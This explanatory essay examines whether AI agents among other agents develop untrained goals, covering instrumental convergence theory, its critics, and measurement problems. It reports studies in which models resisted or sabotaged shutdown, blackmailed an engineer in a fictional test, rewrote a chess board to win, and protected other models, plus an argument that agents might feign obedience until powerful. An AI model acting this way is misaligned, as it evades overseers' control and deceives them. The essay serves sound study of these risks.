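# Whether AI agents acting among other agents develop goals nobody trained into them, and how to test for it

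## What the question means

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to carry out a task. The best-known agents today are language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text) with access to tools such as a web browser, a file system or the controls of a machine. When several agents share an environment, some have behaved as if they had goals that no designer, user or reward specified, such as holding on to resources, protecting other agents from shutdown or benefiting a group. Researchers disagree about what causes this behaviour. The cause affects who can address it, because a developer can change a model's training, while a company that only uses the model can change just its instructions and surroundings.

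An imaginary case helps distinguish the terms. A parcel firm runs three delivery robots, A, B and C, in one building. Copies of the same language model steer the robots, and each copy is instructed to deliver the parcels on its list. The robots share one charger, and the instructions give its location but nothing else about it. After a few days, robot A starts going back to the charger with its battery half full, parking across the contacts and staying there when B or C approaches. A now delivers more parcels than before, and the other two deliver fewer.

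Each robot is an agent in the sense used by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An agent in this sense is a model that repeatedly plans, acts and observes the result. Together the robots form a multi-agent environment, because the result of A's action depends on what B and C do, even if they never exchange messages. Reid and colleagues include any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a file that two agents both write to. A charger with room for one robot is also such a channel. They found that in mid-2026 few firms connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different people could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

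Delivering parcels is the assigned goal because the prompt (the model's written instructions) states it. Keeping the charger, if it is a goal at all, is an unassigned one. It may be an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else, rather than a terminal goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives a literature review as an example of an instrumental goal, since it helps finish a research project. A robot that guards the charger because a flat battery delays parcels has an instrumental goal. If it kept guarding the charger with no parcels left to deliver, the goal would look terminal.

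The distinction between the two can be unclear in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment with a simple game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and used up one key per box. During training, boxes outnumbered keys, so the agent earned more reward by picking up every key. When the researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the agent kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

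The behaviour of a system such as robot A is goal-directed, in the sense used here, if an observer can predict it well by assuming that the system pursues some outcome, and if the system changes its route when something blocks it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts an agent with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were widened, the rock would stay as it was, whereas an agent that learned of the change would act differently. A robot that froze on the contacts because of a software fault would also block the charger, but it would not come back early or move across when B tried the other side. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) scores how well an assumed goal predicts behaviour, though *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that any such measure can be objective. Calling the robot's behaviour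 goal-directed does not imply that it has feelings or intentions like a person's.

The model that steers the robots went through two broad stages of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In the first, pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and a language model learns from them to predict how a text continues. Most of the model's information about robots, batteries and selfish colleagues comes from this stage.

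Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Part of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the results, and the training procedure makes behaviour more or less likely according to its score. Developers usually freeze the model once training is over, so later events in the building change the input to robot A's model but not the model itself.

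### Three things that people call emergent

Writers use the word "emergent" for different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. Sometimes they mean an instrumental goal that one agent forms because other agents are around. If Robot A were alone in the building, it would have no reason to guard the charger. The presence of B and C makes guarding useful, but the goal, if there is one, belongs to A.

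Sometimes they mean a goal that an agent takes over from another agent. Suppose B can read A's activity log and soon begins to guard the charger too. Menon and colleagues tested something close to this in a simulated trading firm. They instructed each model to maximise profit, while a stream of messages pressed it to cut emissions instead. Working alone for 30 steps, every model kept to profit except GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker one. The researchers then gave the stronger models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had shifted to cutting emissions, and let them continue for ten steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to put emissions first, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to profit. The rival goal came from the messages, not from any model, but some models that had resisted it on their own adopted it when they continued from a predecessor's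 record.

The remaining use of the term is for behaviour that a group shows but none of its members shows when considered individually. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for this. In its termite example, the goal of building a mound predicts the colony's behaviour very well, though it makes little sense to attribute that goal to one termite. Its AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only filters posts or raises engagement, but together they push users' politics in one direction.

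Each of the three robots in the building might have the harmless habit of docking whenever a neighbour leaves, so that a visiting robot from another firm never finds the charger free. "The three keep the charger to themselves" would then describe the group but not any one robot. Hammond and colleagues called the whole topic speculative for advanced agents, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among agents built on language models.

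Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others, and neither do the remedies. Retraining A might remove a goal that A formed by itself. Hiding A's log from B would stop B from copying the goal. A group-level goal could survive both, since every robot might pass when inspected individually.

### Five places the guarding could come from

Take robot A alone. At least five different histories would produce the same sight at the charger.

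Reward is the most direct way training could produce such a goal. Suppose the developers trained the model in simulated buildings and scored it on parcels delivered. In some runs the robot happened to hog the charger, those runs scored well, and training strengthened whatever had produced them. The scoring then rewarded guarding the charger, although nobody had written that into it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests that this could happen widely, since many real tasks require resources and training could therefore repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. The paper presents this as an argument about what training might do.

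Or the guarding may have generalised from training on something else. The model may never have encountered a charger in training, but it may have practised office scheduling, where booking the meeting room early was the right move. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. In its best-known example, an agent was trained to reach a coin that always lay at the end of a game level, so the training rewarded getting to the end just as much as getting the coin.

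*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a case with a second agent. The learner had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained beside an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the learner continued to follow the partner and kept losing points.

Language models generalise in stranger ways than this. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for fine-tuning data that reads like ordinary training material but produces an unrelated behaviour. The search found 6,575 such datasets covering eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

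The count doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way, because the team went looking for these datasets. But Ye and colleagues do cite a case from ordinary training, in which business-skills data made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. So a developer who reads through the training data and finds nothing about guarding chargers has not ruled out training as the cause.

The third possibility is imitation. Human writing contains many machines that defend their power supply, and a model that learned to continue such writing may act the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers imitation as one of three explanations for why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, in a fictional test, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The other two are that post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, or that the conduct had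 spread from some other part of post-training. The imitation explanation is that post-training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

The researchers settled on a gap in safety training as the explanation for the blackmail, since that training consisted almost entirely of chat at the time, without tool use. In a related scenario, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Reinforcement learning did not make the behavior worse in their experiments, which counts against the two rival explanations. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character, with many stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because such stories might suppress blackmail whatever produced it.

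The prompt may also have suggested the guarding. "Deliver every parcel, whatever it takes" comes close to an order to hold the charger. How much wording can do is clear from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which re-examined a test by the group Palisade Research. A model works through maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead and asked in only 7% of 1,000 runs. With advance notice that it must allow a shutdown, it did so in 84%. Once the prompt stated that this instruction outranked every other, the figure was 100%, and it stayed there when the message added that a newer model would replace this one. (The count was strict: a model that paused to save its work counted as not complying.)

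Prompt wording may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that self-protective sabotage fell to almost nothing when prompts stopped stressing the goal. It also quotes Song, a researcher whose team saw models protect other models from shutdown, as saying her team's prompts contained no such emphasis.

Finally, robot A may have reasoned during the run that it should stay at the charger because delivering parcels takes battery, the charger holds only one robot, and B usually arrives at noon. That would require no earlier reward for guarding, and no story or hint. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The rate varied with the strength,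 clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. So the prompt and the reasoning can both contribute to the behavior in a single run.

People disagree about what this last origin amounts to. In the discussion beneath the Google DeepMind post, one of the investigators separated a narrow inference (shutdown would stop this task, so prevent it) from a general tendency to preserve itself, which training might instil, and argued that the narrow inference is enough to explain the results. A critic replied that the narrow inference is all anybody had feared. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals will find the same instrumental goals useful, requires only that an agent draw the inference in many tasks. Both could accept the same account of robot A's reasoning in one task, but they would disagree about whether it is evidence of how robot A would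 reason in a different task.

### What "without being trained in" can mean

Taken literally, goals in capable models can't arise without training, because developers train every such model. A robot that works out the value of a charger does so with planning skills it got from training. Kenton and colleagues make a related point about thermostats. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so by their test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do pass the test. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

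The useful version of the question is whether the behaviour would appear if the developers had left out a given part of the training. If the reward in the simulated buildings causes the guarding, a model that never trained there should leave the charger alone. If imitation causes it, the guarding should weaken in a model that never read about self-protecting machines. If the guarding survives each of these omissions but stops when the firm rewrites the prompt or installs two more chargers, it comes from the instructions or the situation.

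A goal is untrained in the strong sense only if the agent works it out for itself, because that takes general competence but no training toward that particular goal. A goal that generalised from other training, or that came from stories, is untrained in the weaker sense that nobody intended the agent to have it. A goal that reward reinforced was trained in, even if by accident.

The comparison must not change the agent's abilities. If all reinforcement learning is removed, robot A may no longer be able to find the charger, and then the absence of guarding proves nothing.

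Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a comparison of this kind. They pretrained two fairly small language models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text without most of its discussion of AI. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with more of the remaining text so that both models trained on the same amount. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered two actions, where the bad one brought some general advantage such as more resources or escape from shutdown. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

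Text about AI therefore contributed to those choices, but the model made some of them without it. The numbers need careful interpretation, because choosing at random would produce the bad action half the time and answering a question is very different from steering a robot among rivals. Still, this is the right kind of evidence, and it is scarce because it is expensive. Each of these models took roughly 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, and the largest commercial models cost far more.

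Researchers therefore often estimate the answer with influence functions, methods that pick out the training examples most responsible for a given output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates in *Under the Influence* by retraining small models on controlled selections of data. The examples the methods picked out were relevant on average but did not always contain the property under study. Such a method might trace robot A's guarding to texts in which nobody guards anything, and only retraining without those texts would show whether they mattered.

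## The theoretical argument and its critics

Robot A could work out during a run that the charger is worth holding, without any training toward that goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave an early version of the argument for expecting such inferences from capable agents in general, whatever their goals. He argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal will not be safe unless its designers take care, because almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from altering the goal. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless somebody designs against them. He also allowed for exceptional systems that would have reason to alter their own goals.

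Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument in the form that later writers quote. The first part is the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any terminal goal, so knowing that a system is intelligent reveals little about what it will pursue. This is a claim about what is possible, not about how easily an engineer could give a system a chosen goal. The second part is instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

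Staying switched on is the usual example, since a machine that is switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Another example is an agent keeping its current goal. If the owner of a paperclip-making agent reprogrammed it to minimise paperclips, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so the agent's current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

If the argument works, an observer who knew nothing about robot A's assigned goal could still predict that the robot would look after its power supply. But Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally and didn't specify how wide the "wide range of goals" was.

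### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced that phrase with something countable. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical models in which an agent's actions move its environment between a finite number of states. A reward function, R, gives each state a number. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, so an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

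Power, in their sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They defined it for each state s as follows:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it cannot control. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

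Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to an alcove with a single exit, into room W. The right corridor leads to a lobby that opens onto rooms X, Y and Z. The robot stays for good in whichever room it enters, and only the rooms carry any reward. If each room's reward is drawn at random, independently and evenly between 0 and 1, each room is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four rooms are on the right, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions.

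The POWER scores agree. From the alcove the robot can get only W's reward, which averages 1/2, so the alcove's POWER is 1/2. From the lobby it can pick the best of three rooms, and the largest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so the lobby's POWER is 3/4. (The number 3/4 turns up twice only because the rewards are evenly spread. With a lopsided spread, right would still win three times in four, while the lobby's POWER would be some other number.)

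The theorem does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The largest reward is in W in six of them and in a room on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for cases where the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, and the agent has no other way to reach either set. In these cases, among all the reshufflings of any reward function, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what their paper means by "most reward functions".

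The argument applies naturally to shutdown, because many models represent a switched-off machine as a single state it can never leave. Turner and colleagues considered agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They proved that avoiding the shutdown state is optimal under most reward functions, as long as there are enough other states to settle in. In their Pac-Man example, the rules of the game stay the same, but the score is replaced by any assignment of rewards to states. Being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of different lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, though most of them look nothing like the real score. The proof doesn't assume that the agent fears death or has any other human-like instinct. The same reasoning can also favour gentle behaviour. A robot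 in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it closes off options.

The proof applies only to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and Turner and colleagues noted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, although they expected their main conclusions to carry over. The result about average reward covers where agents settle but not the route they take. In one environment that Turner and colleagues built, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Reshuffling also gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues conceded this but added that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

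The theorem's largest omission is training. A network trained on a reward can learn something other than the behavior that reward makes optimal, as did the agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The gap is wider for language models, because they spend pretraining predicting text, with no reward attached to states of the world. The theorem gives a reason to expect that holding a charger, a budget, or a lock on a shared file would often help an agent, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model will act on that advantage.

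### Options that no measure of power can rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) precisely identifies a limit to the argument, even as an account of what would benefit an agent. Tarsney thinks the argument contains a truth, and he tries to state it without the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. It maximises expected utility, meaning it gives each outcome a score and picks the option with the best average score. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the scores at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

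Some of his results support Omohundro and Bostrom. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival usually fits the pattern, since a running agent can choose to do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Where one set of options contains only a relabelled copy of the other, as with the rooms at the fork, the guarantee can be weaker. The agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but in some cases no more likely.

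But most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Plan 1 lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three at 1/3 each. Plan 2 lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take Plan 1, because Plan 2 leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad outcome. An agent that cares about a single outcome should take Plan 2, because it gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

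No answer to the question of which plan gives more power would predict the choices of both agents. Tarsney proved more generally that every complete ranking of positions by power fails, in some cases, to predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

Robot A faces choices of this kind. Staying on the charger protects it from a flat battery, while leaving early gives it a better chance of making a distant delivery on time. To predict what it will do, we need to know how its instructions or training lead it to weigh a late parcel against an undelivered one.

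Tarsney's own reply is that the difficulty shrinks as the power at stake grows. Absolute power would be the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, so no position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The argument therefore applies again to an agent with a good chance of getting such control, unless the attempt would require large sacrifices or the agent's prospects are already excellent. He thinks that convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for so much control and every bid for power carries large risks.

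Multi-agent environments contain rivals, which is one of the conditions under which Tarsney expects the argument to be least informative. But many test environments are tiny. If robot A's only goal is to get its parcels delivered, and delivery depends on one charger, then controlling the charger gives it close to absolute power in that environment. An agent may therefore seek power more readily in a sparse simulation than in an office with many alternatives.

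### Useful things that agents leave alone

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pointed out that Bostrom's thesis joins two claims: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, and that agents will therefore pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice the others for one. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

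Thorstad mainly argues against the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. That fear rests on the much stronger premise that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which he argues the theorem doesn't establish. Some of his objections also apply to goals as modest as reaching a charger.

One objection concerns the counting of states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would go in, designers have an easy way to retire them. If agents would instead treat Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, the number of states is not a good guide to their behaviour. A defender can answer that an agent's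 rewards for near-identical states would not vary independently. That seems right, but then the prediction depends on which reward functions are realistic, which the theorem does not settle.

Thorstad also objects that reshuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent. An agent that values shutdown above everything else acts on that value, even though most reshufflings of its values would make it avoid shutdown. The number of such reshufflings matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the reshuffled values, and Turner and colleagues did not model how agents acquire values. Thorstad gives the example of his own choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. His options include more ways to harm her than to help her, so most reshufflings of his values would favour a crime, but adding another crime to the options would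 not make him more likely to commit one.

This is the most damaging objection, because the theorem relies entirely on our not knowing the agent's goal, and it makes the answer depend on training. Thorstad is optimistic about training, but on thinner evidence. He asked GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, whether it would give every living human a tumour in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also doubts that a language model would repeat the mistake of the game-playing agent that hoarded keys, since any current model can explain why hoarding them is pointless. But Anthropic's blackmail tests suggest that a good answer in chat is weak evidence of how a model will act when it has tools, and a model may well explain a mistake correctly and still make it.

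Defenders also reply that Turner and colleagues presented power-seeking as what to expect from an arbitrary reward function in the absence of other information, an expectation that later evidence can change. Tarsney argues that, if nothing is known about an agent, a built-in aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. He adds that exact probabilities hardly matter when the stakes are extreme, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. But people usually do know something about an agent. Developers train models to follow instructions and avoid harm, and the text that models learn from is full of human scruples as well as ambition.

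Thorstad's doubts about world domination don't apply to small unassigned goals, such as guarding a charger. Guarding a charger overrides few scruples, so an agent with ordinary values might do it, much as decent people save seats in a crowded café. But Thorstad's distinction between something being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it still applies, so nobody can infer that an agent will guard a charger just because the charger is valuable to it.

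*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) takes a similar middle position. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program can check whether an answer deserves its reward.) According to the paper, capability and goal-directedness make convergent behaviour useful under some conditions, but agents with different goals may also need different intermediate steps. On this view, the safety concern remains, but the critics have changed what the evidence has to show. To look for that evidence, the researchers gave successive saved versions of a language model, OLMo-3, six kinds of task based on the classic drives. A second model scored each response from 0 to 1, and the result is the share of responses that score at least 0.5. This measures how the model reasons in text and only indirectly what it would do among other agents.

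### Two learners in a maze

Turner and colleagues do not treat the other robots in their theorem as agents with goals of their own. They conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they did not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

One agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone proposed. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses any. Agents compete for power, at least in part, once they want different things and will not give way. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might also deprive an AI of some options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

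Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied the question by simulating two agents, a "human" and an "AI", moving on a grid. Extending POWER to two agents is awkward because each agent's best policy depends on what the other does, and several combinations of policies may be stable. Harris and Suo avoided this problem by letting the agents learn in turn.

The researchers drew a reward function for each of two agents, a human and an AI. The human first learned its best policy in an environment where the AI moved at random. They then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn its best response to it. Finally, they put the two together, calculated how much future reward each could expect from every joint position, and averaged the results over many pairs of reward functions to get a POWER score for each agent at each position. The order of learning reflects an assumption that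 a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would be effectively fixed while it learned.

When both agents always had the same rewards, they valued the same positions. On a nine-cell grid, the human's score was slightly higher when the AI was in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal.

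Harris and Suo then made the two reward functions statistically independent, so that knowing one agent's revealed nothing about the other's. On the nine-cell grid, the agents' POWER scores had a correlation of about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this misalignment by default, because unrelated terminal goals had produced conflicting instrumental goals. When they mixed in pairs of identical reward functions, the conflict disappeared only once the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2.

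A maze with 31 cells gave the same pattern. Here Harris and Suo also varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could stand in the same cell. These are the correlations between the two agents' POWER scores, with independent rewards throughout:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

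For short-sighted agents, the ban on sharing a cell weakened the conflict. Two agents side by side block each other's next step, so they have a shared interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted agents, the ban made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right, and the AI's POWER was highest in exactly the positions from which it could trap the human there. Harris and Suo noticed that this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. The blocking position became valuable because of the maze's shape, the ban on sharing a cell and the AI's far-sightedness, although they had not set out to reward trapping. This is the theoretical result most similar to robot A parked across the contacts.

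The set-up builds in some of the conflict, though. Harris and Suo attached each random reward to a joint position, so the human's reward depended on where the AI stood, even when the two could walk through each other. An AI that moves to increase its own reward will therefore often lower the human's. For delivery robots, by contrast, a neighbour's position matters only if the neighbour is in the way. The results with blocking are more informative because the agents obstruct each other, but those results depend on the same kind of reward.

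The human also cannot respond to the AI, because the human's policy was fixed before the AI learned anything. That may suit a scenario with a dominant AI, but it is a poor model of three robots that run on the same language model. With such robots, the worry is instead that two agents with the same goal might each hoard resources because neither can be sure that the other will finish the job. Harris and Suo's method cannot test this, because their AI learns with full information about the human's policy.

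### Pressures outside the reward function

An agent in these models starts with a goal, and the question is what else it would find useful. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in *Multi-agent safety*, a post from 2020, how agents come by their goals when they train together. He imagined a virtual world that rewards agents for gathering food. To gather more than their rivals, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions. The reward function covers only food. The rest of the pressure comes from the rivals, and it keeps growing because the rivals keep improving. (Agents that learned to use tools while playing hide-and-seek are a well-known small example.)

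Ngo worried that some of these habits would become lasting motives. Gathering resources and building coalitions would help in almost every situation the agents met, so training would reinforce them repeatedly. If a company then fine-tuned such an agent to work as a chief executive who doesn't hoard resources for itself, the agent might lose its old motive, or it might keep the motive and infer that the best way to serve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thought the pretence more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the motive means undoing a very long period of reinforcement.

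He noted that this differs from Bostrom's argument, and the difference matters for testing. If developers left out the shared training, a motive reinforced by years of simulated competition should not appear, but an instrumental goal of Bostrom's kind should still appear in any agent that can reason its way to it.

As a remedy, Ngo proposed putting human commands into the virtual world, giving agents large rewards for obeying them, and making the commands conflict with what the agents already wanted. Readers raised two objections. Agents might obey only because they had learned that disobedience gets them killed, and stop obeying once they left the simulation. And if a population obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can gain by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", which puts pressure on the others to distrust commands. This example illustrates Ngo's own point, since nobody in it wrote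 a reward for impersonation.

It is unclear how far the argument applies to current language models, which get much of their ability from text rather than from competing in a virtual world. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a model could still pick up some traits that competition produces, because evolution plausibly favoured vengefulness, deception and spite toward outsiders in the humans who wrote the text. They also point to selection after training, when users and developers keep the agents that perform well and discard others.

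Living in groups has also made people cooperative. Honesty, like deception, presumably developed through dealings with others. In a discussion of Ngo's views, one reader gave this as a reason for optimism about training agents together. Another replied that honesty is advantageous within a group that can reward it, and that humans who deal with AI agents may be outside that group. Natural selection also favours helping relatives, because they share many of one's genes, but a training procedure for AI agents need not include anything similar.

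Hammond and colleagues leave open whether interaction will make agents more cooperative or more prone to conflict. They expect more cooperation if training rewards it, and think that rewarding agents for beating each other could lead to more conflict. They also report a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language-model agents repeatedly played a game where individuals gain by being selfish but the group does better if they cooperate. Each generation could inherit the strategies that had worked for the last. Populations of Claude agents kept cooperating at about 80–90%, while GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations frequently fell below 60%. The game and the selection were the same for all three, so the outcome can depend heavily on the model, and knowing that agents interact is not enough to predict whether they will become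 more cooperative.

### Goals that belong to a group

Robots A, B and C might also pursue something together that none of them pursues alone. The convergence argument is harder to apply here because it derives further goals from a given goal, and a group need not have one. Hammond and colleagues argue that once a group behaves as if it had a goal, seeking power, preserving itself or competing with other groups could be useful to the group even if it is no use to the members individually.

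They suggest that this could happen when agents come to rely on one another. Suppose robot C cannot deliver parcels until robot B has sorted them, and B cannot sort them until robot A has unloaded the van. Keeping A running then serves all three jobs. The group might act to prevent A's shutdown, even though A on its own would have allowed it.

Hammond and colleagues think that advanced AI agents might form such collectives more easily than animals do, since software can share information, copy itself and change its behaviour quickly. A collective of this kind would be difficult to detect, because researchers who look inside a single model for signs of a goal may find nothing if the goal exists only in how the agents interact. Formal methods exist for detecting abilities that emerge in groups, but they take a lot of computation, and nobody had shown convincingly that they work in practice.

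Hammond and colleagues offered no case study for emergent agency, the only risk in their report without one. They cited simple construction robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination, but had no comparable example among advanced AI agents. The incident in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves came in July 2026, seventeen months after the report.

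## How goal-directed behaviour is measured

Claims that an AI agent has goals of its own often rest on a transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did in one run. Suppose robot A writes "If I leave now, B will take the charger" and then stays where it is. This is a good reason to investigate, but one transcript doesn't show how often A does this, whether A would have stayed if B had been elsewhere, or whether a robot with no interest in the charger could have produced the same transcript.

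*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words. But her researchers had recorded her most impressive signs without asking how often a fitting combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting his signs.

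Some research on AI agents has a similar weakness. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models playing chess against a strong program, in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Rewriting the board is hard to explain as an accident, but the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks. Its reasoning was that the agent might be trying to confuse its opponent, although unexpected moves can also result from weak play.

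An agent's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of its goals either. In another experiment that Summerfield and colleagues cite, models often changed their answer to match a hint, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases.

Any behaviour fits some goal after the fact, so careful counting would not solve the whole problem. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. Under some way of scoring outcomes, exactly that sequence of twitches scores highest, so formally the creature is pursuing its goal perfectly.

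Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a stronger version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine might infer what people want. They treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a "planner" that turns it into actions. Robot A may have the goal of occupying the charger and plan well. It may have the goal of leaving the charger free but always choose the worst means to that end. Or it may have no goal and follow a fixed rule that happens to keep it at the charger. All three explanations can predict the same movements in every building, so watching A for longer won't distinguish between them.

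Preferring the simplest account doesn't identify the goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one, and that the account with no goal is simpler than either. Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour must therefore assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals, and behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

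MacDermott's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, assumes that an agent with a goal chooses better options more often than worse ones and that its mistakes are otherwise random. The score is how much better one can predict the agent's choices by assuming it has the goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

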